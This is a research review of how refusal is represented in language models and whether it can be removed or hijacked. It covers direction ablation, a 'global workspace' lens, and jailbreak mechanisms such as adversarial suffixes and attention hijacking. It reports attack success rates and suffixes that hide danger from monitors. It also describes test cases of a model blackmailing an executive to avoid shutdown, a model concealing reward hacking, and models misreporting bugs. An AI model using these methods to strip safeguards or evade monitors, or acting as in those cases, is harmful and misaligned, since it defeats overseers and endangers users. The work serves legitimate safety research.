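Refusal would be harder to remove only if it persisted after one direction was removed. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) report that it does persist in some models. They grouped harmful prompts by the similarity of their activations and subtracted the average harmless activation from the centre of each group, which gave 16 related directions per model. They then searched for the combination of two to seven directions whose removal produced the most harmful answers.

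| Attack success rate (%) | None removed | One | Two | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 8 | 59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 15 | 82 | 88 |
| Qwen-7B | 43 | 81 | 84 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 78 | 89 | 96 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7 | 39 | 93 | 95 |

The comparison favours the larger sets because Piras and colleagues chose each combination by trying many and measuring how often the attack succeeded, while the single direction was an ordinary difference-in-means vector. They also tested a single direction found with Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method. Removing it succeeded 92% of the time in Gemma-2-9B, nearly as often as removing seven of their own directions, so one well-chosen direction was enough in that model. In Llama-3-8B the gradient method reached only 32%, so the case for several directions is stronger there.

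The Llama-2 result also depends on the system prompt, which Piras and colleagues left in place. Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6% for one direction with the system prompt and 79.9% without it, but Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% figure. The unmodified models also behaved differently in the two studies, although both used HarmBench. Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to 43% of the requests in one study and 7% in the other, so small differences between the studies' results mean little.

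More recent models give the best evidence that one direction may not be enough. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, studied Qwen3 models, which reason at length before they answer. The method trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations and ranks directions by how strongly they affect its output. Removing one, three and five directions gave attack success rates of 52%, 83% and 92% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 20%, 62% and 73% in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were only 6%, 17% and 19%. Removing random directions had no effect on refusal in the two larger models, so general damage does not explain the increases.

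Ablating a single direction chosen in other ways succeeded at most 23% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model. But in experiments by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, mostly on Qwen3 models, ablating one direction succeeded about 90% of the time on average. The two studies may differ in the direction they chose, the layers they changed or how they judged answers. Winninger calls measurement the main problem with the work, because a language model used as a judge can give a different verdict when its instructions change.

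Adding the main direction to Qwen3-8B made it refuse harmless requests. Adding the second direction sometimes did too, but it soon made the output meaningless, and adding the others had little or no effect. Removing only the extra directions was a much less effective attack. These directions seem able to support refusal but not to produce it reliably by themselves, unlike the parallel pathways that fail-closed training is meant to create.

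### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety: they may lack a capability, or the request may be incomplete or treat the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

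Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The team used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each kind. Stronger steering made the model refuse more prompts of both kinds, until it refused almost everything. Any two directions will look alike at that point, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. At those strengths, the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was still broadly the same across directions, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen was an exception and barely changed the refusal rate at the reported strength.

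The choice of direction did change how the model refused. Directions from requests that treated the model as human made it stress that it was not a person, those from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion, and safety directions made it warn about harm or illegality.

A simple model shows how 11 distinct directions can act as one control. Suppose that each direction dᵢ combines a shared component u with a component eᵢ of its own, all of them unit vectors at right angles:

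dᵢ = √c u + √(1 − c) eᵢ.

Any two of the d's then have cosine similarity c. Let c = 0.5, in the middle of the observed range, and suppose that whether the model refuses depends only on the projection onto u, while the e's affect the wording. Adding a·dᵢ to an activation raises that projection by about 0.71a for every i. Steering along any of the d's therefore has the same effect on refusal, and needs only about 40% more strength to match the effect of steering along u.

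Ablation works less well in this model. If the refusal signal lies along u, ablating dᵢ removes only a fraction c of it, which is half, and the other half may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 directions gives a better estimate of u, because the shared component stays the same and the separate ones shrink. Ablating the average removes a fraction

c / (c + (1 − c)/11) ≈ 0.92.

Joad and colleagues' ablation results fit this pattern. They measured the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing. Ablating the individual directions stopped between 0 and 14% of these refusals in Gemma, 14 and 39% in Llama, and 1 and 74% in Qwen. Ablating a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81%, 70% and 87%. Noise may explain part of the variation, since each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type. The paper also states that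 safety refusals collapse when the direction from a set of safety prompts is ablated, which is hard to reconcile with the 2 to 14% of refusals that ablating this direction stopped here.

Joad and colleagues found further evidence of a shared component using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features from a much larger learned set. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few. Different languages also seem to share a refusal component. Wang et al. (2025) report in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a refusal direction extracted in one language with safety training also works in others.

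The shared component does not account for all refusals. After Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, the models still refused about 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Wang, Miehling and colleagues had similarly found that one dimension was enough for safety refusals but not for refusal in general. Safety refusals matter most to the hijacking claim, and they appear to be more centralized than other refusals. A developer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless but badly worded requests may need more than one direction.

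### Layers and written reasoning

Refusal can depend on a single direction without depending on a single layer. One researcher repeated the original experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then varied which layer each direction came from. Ablating the best layer's direction throughout the network stopped 97% of refusals on 100 harmful prompts. Ablating each layer's own direction at all 32 layers also stopped 97%, and doing so at every layer except the best one stopped 98%. The researcher concluded that refusal is spread redundantly over the layers.

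The experiment shows that neither finding the direction nor intervening on it requires the best layer. It is weaker evidence of redundancy, because anything the untouched layer writes to the residual stream reaches the next layer, where the ablation can remove it. A researcher could show redundancy by blocking refusal in some layers and finding that the others still produce it. In all three versions, the intervention covered nearly the whole network, and refusal disappeared.

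In reasoning models, refusal can also depend on the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. When they kept the reasoning it had written without steering and steered only the answer, it complied with 39% of the requests. When they removed the reasoning, it complied with 70%. The original reasoning evidently helped the model refuse even though steering had changed its activations.

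When the model could also rewrite its reasoning under steering, it complied with 94% of the requests. Given this new reasoning without steering, it complied with 48%, so the text alone accounted for about half of the effect.

Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading refusal over activations and text makes reasoning models more resistant to attacks that alter only the activations. Their results give little support for this in ordinary use. The resistance appeared when they held the original reasoning fixed, but an attacker who steers the model from the start will also corrupt the reasoning, so the text is not an independent backup. The study covers one fairly small model, and Winninger's results for the larger Qwen3 models suggest that single-direction attacks can fail even when the model is free to write new reasoning.

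### Three ways to count directions

Claims that refusal has one direction or many often use different measures of centralization. One measure is the number of distinct directions that can affect refusal. Joad and colleagues extracted 11, and a cone contains infinitely many. But the decision to refuse can still depend on a single value when many directions affect it, and a high count does not by itself protect the model.

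Another measure of centralization is the minimum number of directions needed to disable refusal. A single successful attack sets an upper limit on this number. The limit is one for most of the older models, provided the attacker finds a good direction and, with Llama-2, deletes the system prompt. Tests by Piras and colleagues suggest two for Llama-3-8B, but one direction almost always disables refusal in its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, so it is doubtful that Llama-3-8B requires two.

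The number of directions an attacker must remove is much harder to establish. Showing that an attacker needs to remove at least three would require ruling out every choice of one or two, and there are infinitely many choices. A failed attack may mean only that the attacker picked the wrong direction, as the results for Gemma-2-9B illustrate. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) likewise cautions that even if a model's representation of refusal is multi-dimensional, an attacker may not need to remove several directions.

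The hijacking claim concerns this last number, because it determines how much an attacker has to do. The strongest evidence that it can exceed one comes from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the attack success rate was only 19% even after five directions were removed. Winninger also saw an unexplained drop in that model's general ability after the edits and suggests that the method may be at fault, so a better-chosen direction might still succeed.

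## The shared workspace found in language models

The best evidence for a hub that many unrelated functions share comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They worked mostly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a small shared channel that many specialised systems in the brain can read. If behaviours such as refusal or honesty depend on such a channel, interfering with it could change several of them at once.

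### How the Jacobian lens works

The method looks for representations of words the model could say, whether or not it is about to say them. It starts from the activation h at layer ℓ and token t. A tiny change to this activation passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that token and at every later one. For small changes the effect is proportional, so a change twice as large has twice the effect. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions:

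∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), where t′ is the same token or a later one.

Its values depend on the text, because the same small change may lead to one word in a passage about zoos and another in a passage about tax. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the matrix over token positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Effects peculiar to one passage shrink in the average, and what remains is the activation's general tendency to make the model say certain words. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J(ℓ) and then applies the model's own last steps, a normalization and the fixed matrix W that scores every possible token:

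scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) h).

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list that a person can read. Each row of the product W J(ℓ) is the vector for one token. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the projection of the activation onto that vector, as with the refusal direction. Researchers can also add these vectors, ablate them, or swap one for another.

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has entries, so the vectors overlap, and a combination of enough of them can produce any activation at all. Only a few are strongly active at once, however. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that a small number of the vectors can build by addition alone:

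x = c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least zero and k usually no more than 25.

Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, like the cones of refusal directions, and J-space is all of these cones together.

J-space is therefore narrow in a different way from refusal, which uses the same direction for every prompt. The vectors of J-space spread over most of the residual stream's dimensions, but only a few are in use at a time. To suppress the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues had to reselect the most active vectors at every token.

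### Where it operates and how much it holds

The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Earlier layers give unreadable lists, and in the last few layers the lists match the token the model is about to write. Within the workspace, about 25 vectors are typically active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the workspace at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

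The rest of the network gives this small share unusual weight. In the workspace layers, MLPs amplified J-space vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A few attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content from one token to later ones. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that did this best, then planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. The model named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%, while switching off random heads did not lower the rate. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's ordinary predictions at only 5% of positions. So, at least for this task, the workspace is somewhat concentrated in the network's components as well as in its representations.

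### What depends on it

In one experiment the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". Other questions required an unspoken intermediate step. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

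These swaps alone do not show that J-space is special, since the model may represent a spider in many other ways, and swapping those might work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore extracted a vector for each concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 6 to 15% of the variance. They swapped each part separately, then swapped the remainder again while holding the relevant J-space content at its normal value, so that later layers could not write the new concept into J-space.

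| Share of swaps that worked | Lens vectors | Part inside J-space | Remainder | Remainder, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The rows use different standards of success. In the first, the new item had to be among the model's five most likely answers, and in the second it had to be the most likely. Within each row, the small part inside J-space produced most of the effect, and the last column suggests that much of the remainder's effect also passed through J-space. In this sense, J-space is a bottleneck for these two tasks.

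The evidence that many functions reuse the same representation is more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another and asked the model about its capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates the result with a swap of France for China that changed all four answers correctly. But countries worked best, with 42 successes in 48 trials. Months worked less often, animals rarely worked, and numbers never worked in 48 trials. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across all four categories, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the lens had found little trace of the original concept, so either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or the lens misses how it represents them.

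Instructions in a prompt can also change what the workspace holds. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model had "orange" in its J-space but nothing about fruit in its output. When told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, it had "python" in its J-space, while a probe on the rest of the activation still detected JavaScript. Instructions worked poorly for keeping a concept out of J-space. The concept appeared there about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it.

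Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the workspace, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens for all these tasks, including those it did not influence, so finding a word in J-space does not show that the model is using it.

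Suppressing the workspace as a whole had similarly selective effects. The researchers removed the ten most active vectors at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and summaries, translations and analogies became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

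### Reading what the model leaves unsaid

For a developer, the most immediate use is auditing. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues ablated the vectors for words that marked the scenario as artificial.

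The auditors learned something from the experiment that they could not see in the model's good behaviour. The experiment also showed that someone with access to the activations can make a model behave worse by removing a few dozen vectors, none of which represents ethics or refusal. The effect was limited, since the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong.

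The change probably isn't due only to what the model wrote. Ablating the vector for "fictional" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may reason differently afterward. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. But about 52 of the original 180 runs also lacked such a statement, and none of them ended in blackmail. If the missing statement fully explained the change, about four of them should have, based on the 7% rate seen after the ablation. Four expected cases are too few to settle the question.

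The lens also found signs of a hidden aim in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its own training process while concealing that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens on ordinary requests, including simple arithmetic, but never did for a comparison model without the hidden aim. This is a favourable case, because an aim instilled by such narrow training may leave a stronger trace than one acquired in other ways.

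### Training that works through the workspace

If the model reasons with representations of what it might say, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there, even when nobody asks about it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through ten thousand tasks with a question, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. To produce good answers, they gave the model passages from Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They then deleted those passages and trained the model on the answers alone. The training included no demonstrations of honest behaviour in the tasks.

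Nobody interrupted the model during the two tests. In the first, the model followed an agent that had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and it was asked for a progress report. In the second, it was given a professional role with a hidden instruction to mislead the user. A grader scored the answers from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception. The researchers also repeated the tests after ablating the vectors for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active. They ablated 176 vectors in the first test and 63 in the second.

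| Dishonesty score | Before training | Before training, ablated | After training | After training, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the invented bug, the ablation undid about five sixths of the improvement. It left the untrained model's score unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely cause. On the hidden instruction, it undid only about a quarter of the improvement. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, but this overstates the reversal because the same ablation also made the untrained model worse. With the vectors removed from both models, the trained model was still ahead by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before.

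In the first test, the model returned to roughly its old behaviour once the ethical words were removed, so the design appears to fail open, with nothing else keeping the model honest. This is probably not a single point of failure, however. Gurnee and colleagues ablated 176 vectors in all the workspace layers, and they could choose them only because they had compared the model before and after training. Many of the words are close in meaning, so their vectors may overlap, and ablating a handful of directions might have had the same effect. The researchers did not report how few would be enough. The result shows that the improvement depended on one family of representations, but not that it depended on one direction. The second test suggests that the same training also changed the model in ways this ablation did not affect.

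### Danger words before the answer

Safety assessments appear in J-space. When a user mentioned having taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared there while the model was still reading the message. These words did not appear in the same model before it was trained as an assistant.

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of reading into a measurement. They ran 313 dangerous requests and 320 harmless ones that contained alarming words through six open models, and applied the lens at the last token before the answer. In each layer, they counted how many of the lens's top 100 tokens were on a fixed list of 170 safety words. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means the counts don't distinguish the two kinds of request.

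Prosvirnin and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B and an abliterated version of it, edited so that it no longer refused. The original scored 0.973 and gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the dangerous requests, while the abliterated version scored 0.593 and gave harmful answers to 90.4%. They conclude that the edit broke safety "at the level of representation" and did not just change what the model said.

That conclusion goes too far, because their list mixes words about harm, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", with words used to refuse, such as "cannot" and "apologize". A model that no longer refuses would not prepare an apology, so its count would fall even if it still detected the danger. The average count on dangerous requests fell from 442 to 19, but the published totals do not separate the two kinds of words. The lens also measures only what a model is disposed to say. An edited model might still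 distinguish harmful requests internally without this affecting the words it is disposed to produce, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) reports that an ordinary probe can detect danger about equally well in a model that refuses and in one that complies.

The comparison suggests that the two kinds of bottleneck are connected. Prosvirnin and colleagues describe the edit as removing the refusal direction, and after this narrow change, safety vocabulary disappeared from the workspace. This does not show that refusal passes through the workspace, because the refusal direction might feed into J-space and also affect the answer by another route. Similarly, "Spanish" appeared in the lens during tasks that did not depend on it.

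Refusal may bypass the workspace. Classification survived even the widest suppression in Sonnet 4.5, and recognising a plainly harmful request is more like classification than like solving a two-step puzzle. Refusal is also heavily practised. In a model with half a billion parameters, Mosafer found that safety training produced refusals while the danger signal in J-space dropped to chance, though a model that small may not have much of a workspace. None of these studies reports the most direct test, which would be to ablate danger words from a large model's J-space and count its refusals of harmful requests.

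### How far to trust the lens

Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as an approximation to the workspace and list several limitations. It can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". It produces words without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense. The researchers also do not claim that monitoring J-space is sufficient, because a harmful behaviour that a model has practised enough could become automatic and leave no trace there.

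An outside researcher who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request found the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing, especially the arithmetic examples, where intermediate results appeared in successive layers in the right order. The reviewer was more doubtful about using the lens to intervene on the model. If a word's vector only roughly matches the representation the model uses, ablating it leaves part of the concept in place, and adding it introduces an error along with the concept. On this view, the lens is better for suggesting what a model may be doing than for confirming it. If ablation leaves part of a concept in place, the ablation experiments would also understate how much the model depends on the workspace.

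The reviewer's team reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens averaged over only 25 passages. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence that the model computes the answer from the concept. The result was less clear in Qwen, where the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts, so the vector for the intermediate concept may already have contained part of the answer.

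Results from much smaller models are weaker. Mosafer applied a measure like Prosvirnin and colleagues' to chat models with 135 and 360 million parameters and got scores of 0.58 and 0.47, close to chance. The 0.58 score varied considerably between fits of the lens. Prosvirnin and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 0.895. The two studies used different word lists, so the gap may not be due to size alone, but the low scores are a reason not to assume that every language model has a workspace like Claude's.

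### Has anyone hijacked it?

There is very little direct evidence that attackers can exploit the hub. In the Claude experiments, the model's own developers changed its behaviour, using access to its activations that outsiders lack. The abliterated Qwen model did lose its safeguards, but the edit targeted the refusal direction, and the change in J-space may have been a side effect. Mosafer also found that adversarial suffixes could hide danger from a monitor that reads J-space, but fooling the monitor does not show that the attack controlled the model through the workspace.

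An attack through text is conceivable, because prompts can put concepts into J-space and new content can displace old. A single colour word after a list of eight animals pushed most of the animals out. A prompt might similarly crowd out a model's assessment that a request is dangerous. But displacement was far from complete when Sonnet 4.5 was told to hold a concept in mind while solving an arithmetic problem. It rarely had both in J-space at the same token, yet the answer to the problem still appeared there at some point in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it had only the problem to solve. These were harmless exercises, so they don't show whether a safety assessment would be easier or harder to displace.

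Suppressing the entire workspace would probably be a poor jailbreak. It would remove the multi-step reasoning that an attacker seeking expert help needs most, and the model might still refuse obviously harmful requests if those refusals are automatic.

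## What jailbreak prompts do to the refusal direction

If the hijacking claim holds even for attackers who can only write prompts, a successful jailbreak should lower activity along the refusal direction, and that drop should cause the model to comply. Researchers can check for the drop by running a jailbreak and measuring the activations. Showing that the drop causes compliance is harder, because a prompt changes thousands of activations at once and any of them might be responsible.

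### Adversarial suffixes and attention

Most adversarial suffixes look like gibberish. Zou and colleagues introduced the standard way of finding them, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), in 2023. A program repeatedly alters the string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with words of agreement, such as "Sure". The search needs the model's weights, but anyone can paste the finished string into a prompt. Some suffixes work only on the request used in the search, while universal suffixes also work on many other requests.

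Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model from 2023. They ran 128 harmful requests through the model unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the answer, they measured the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random suffixes, so extra text alone does not lower it. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

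Arditi and colleagues traced the fall to attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. For each token, a head collects information from that token and the earlier ones, in proportion to the attention it gives each. They picked the eight heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attended to the request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and their output along the refusal direction dropped.

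A head's attention weights add up to one, so any attention the suffix gains comes from other tokens. Suppose a head would contribute 5 along the refusal direction if it attended only to the request, and nothing if it attended only to the suffix. With 80% of its attention on the request and the rest on the suffix, it contributes 4. If the request's share drops to 20%, it contributes 1. The head still works and the request is still in the prompt, but the head's contribution has fallen by three quarters. An attacker could therefore lower the projection s using text alone.

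This analysis covers one suffix and one 1.8-billion-parameter model, and Arditi and colleagues say it is not comprehensive. They also only observed the heads, and did not test whether forcing the attention back onto the request would restore refusal.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran a much wider test in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each found by a search on a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. They repeated the most important tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three models date from 2024.

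To find how a suffix acts, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and stopped particular later tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly every jailbreak failed when they blocked the template tokens just before the answer, but blocking the opening words of the answer only occasionally made a difference. The suffix also did more than produce an agreeable opening. When they wrote that opening themselves, blocking the template tokens still defeated over 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes.

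They also took 300 pairs of prompts, each with one successful and one failed attempt at the same request, and copied the attention blocks' outputs at the template tokens from the successful attempt into the failed one. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded. The attack therefore passes through a few tokens, which makes this a bottleneck in token position rather than in direction. But the copied outputs contain much besides the refusal direction, so the experiment cannot show that this direction made the difference.

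To measure how far a suffix takes over, let Y be the total output of an attention block at the last template token, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance of the group is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) / |Y|².

The groups' dominance scores add up to one. If the suffix contributes (3, 2) and the request contributes (0, 2), the total is (3, 4), so the suffix's dominance is 17/25 = 0.68 and the request's is 0.32. In the upper half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the GCG suffixes heavily suppressed the request's contribution.

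Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest. The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at refused attempts, so high dominance is not just a by-product of compliance.

Experiments that weakened or strengthened the effect of attention support a causal role for it in suffix attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight and cut the top 1% to a tenth of their size. This lowered the success rate of a set of suffix attacks from 60% to 9% in Gemma, 16% in Qwen and 24% in Llama, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most one percentage point. When they made the search favour suffixes that attract attention, the share of requests on which the average suffix worked rose from 11%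 to 21% in Gemma and from 2% to 9% in Llama. The increase in Qwen, from 35% to 39%, was close to the margin of error.

Hijacked attention is therefore a cause of these jailbreaks, but its link to the refusal direction is less certain. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much a suffix contributes to activity at the template tokens, but left open how this relates to the directions found in earlier studies. If little of the request reaches the template tokens, activity there should fall along the refusal direction and any other direction that carries the request's content. The model can presumably still answer because the answer's tokens can attend to the request directly.

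### Six attacks on the same direction

Most jailbreaks are readable text, and many don't require a search on the model's weights. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong measured the refusal direction under six kinds of attack. These were GCG suffixes, prompts produced by an evolutionary search, requests repeatedly rewritten by another language model, handwritten templates, persuasive rephrasings, and requests with the word order reversed. All six weakened the direction in most cases, by up to 83% compared with the plain requests, as measured by cosine similarity averaged over the layers.

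The same paper reports how often each attack succeeded, using models from 2023 and 2024.

| Attack success rate (%) | GCG suffix | Evolved prompt | Rewriting by a model | Handwritten template | Persuasion | Reversed word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.5 | 0.0 | 18.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 23.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5 | 89.5 | 31.0 | 39.0 | 5.2 | 21.0 |
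| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0 | 81.0 | 32.0 | 47.1 | 2.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0 | 19.0 | 27.0 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 61.0 |

Persuasion never succeeded more than 7.5% of the time, although it too weakened the direction. So attacks that often work and attacks that mostly fail both weaken the refusal direction. This weakening could still be why the successful attempts succeed. If a model refuses whenever s exceeds 2, an attack that halves s from 6 to 3 fails, while one that lowers it to 1.9 succeeds. Averages over all attempts can't show whether the weakening causes success or only coincides with it. Comparing successful and failed attempts with the same attack would be more informative.

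Cosine similarity adds a further uncertainty, because it divides the projection by the length of the activation:

cos(x, r) = (r · x) / |x|.

A long jailbreak may add other content to the activation, such as a role to play or a format to follow. This increases |x| and reduces the cosine with the refusal direction, even if the projection onto that direction has not changed. Arditi and colleagues' comparison with random suffixes helps rule out this explanation for the one jailbreak suffix they studied, but Coalson and Hong's comparison with plain requests does not do so for prompts that add a lot of meaningful text.

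They also ran the attacks on a version of Llama-3-8B that they had trained to spread refusal over several directions. The attacks still reduced activity along the five most active of these directions by 10 to 58%, but the six attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In that model at least, jailbreaks can weaken refusal directions considerably without making the model comply. The evolved prompts are weak evidence that the training helped, though, because they had never succeeded against the original Llama-3-8B either.

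### One mechanism or many

If every jailbreak works by weakening the same signal, an intervention derived from one kind should stop the others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this on four chat models from 2023 and early 2024: two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B. They started with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they averaged the difference that the jailbreak made to the activation at the end of the prompt:

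v = mean(activation with jailbreak − activation without it).

These "jailbreak vectors" had cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, even for types with nothing obvious in common, such as role-play and GCG suffixes. Ball and colleagues then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks of various types that had previously succeeded. On average, 0 to 14% still succeeded, depending on the vector and the model. When they instead subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57 to 71% still succeeded. Adding a jailbreak vector to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27 to 93% of the time, compared with 0 to 19% for a random vector.

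The version published in March 2026 concludes that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism". The vectors clearly share a component that can switch refusal on and off. But subtracting a vector that points against refusal adds some of the refusal direction, which can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Subtracting the vector could therefore block a jailbreak that had succeeded through a different mechanism.

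Ball and colleagues also measured similarity to a harmfulness direction, extracted at a token position that Arditi and colleagues associate with refusal. Most of the successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity, though much less in MPT-7B than in the other models. Larger drops did not consistently go with higher success rates. Hiding a request among harmless writing tasks tended to lower the similarity most, yet one version of this attack succeeded only 33% of the time on the larger Vicuna model. In Qwen, a role-play jailbreak lowered the similarity less but succeeded 97% of the time. Ball and colleagues call this part of their evidence correlational, and suggest that a jailbreak may also work by strengthening the model's tendency to follow instructions.

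Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate on attack methods seen in training, and over 80% accurate in three of the five models. When they left one method out of training and tested the probes on it, average accuracy fell to between roughly 40 and 65% in four models, compared with 50% for guessing. It stayed above 70% in the fifth, Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

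A probe can fail this test even if the attacks share a mechanism, because the methods differed greatly in how often they worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median method succeeded 10% of the time and the best one over 60%. A probe can therefore score well on the methods in its training data by distinguishing the more effective ones, without detecting what makes an attempt succeed, but this doesn't help it classify attempts that use a new method. Its accuracy would also be expected to fall below 50% if the new method resembled old ones with a very different success rate.

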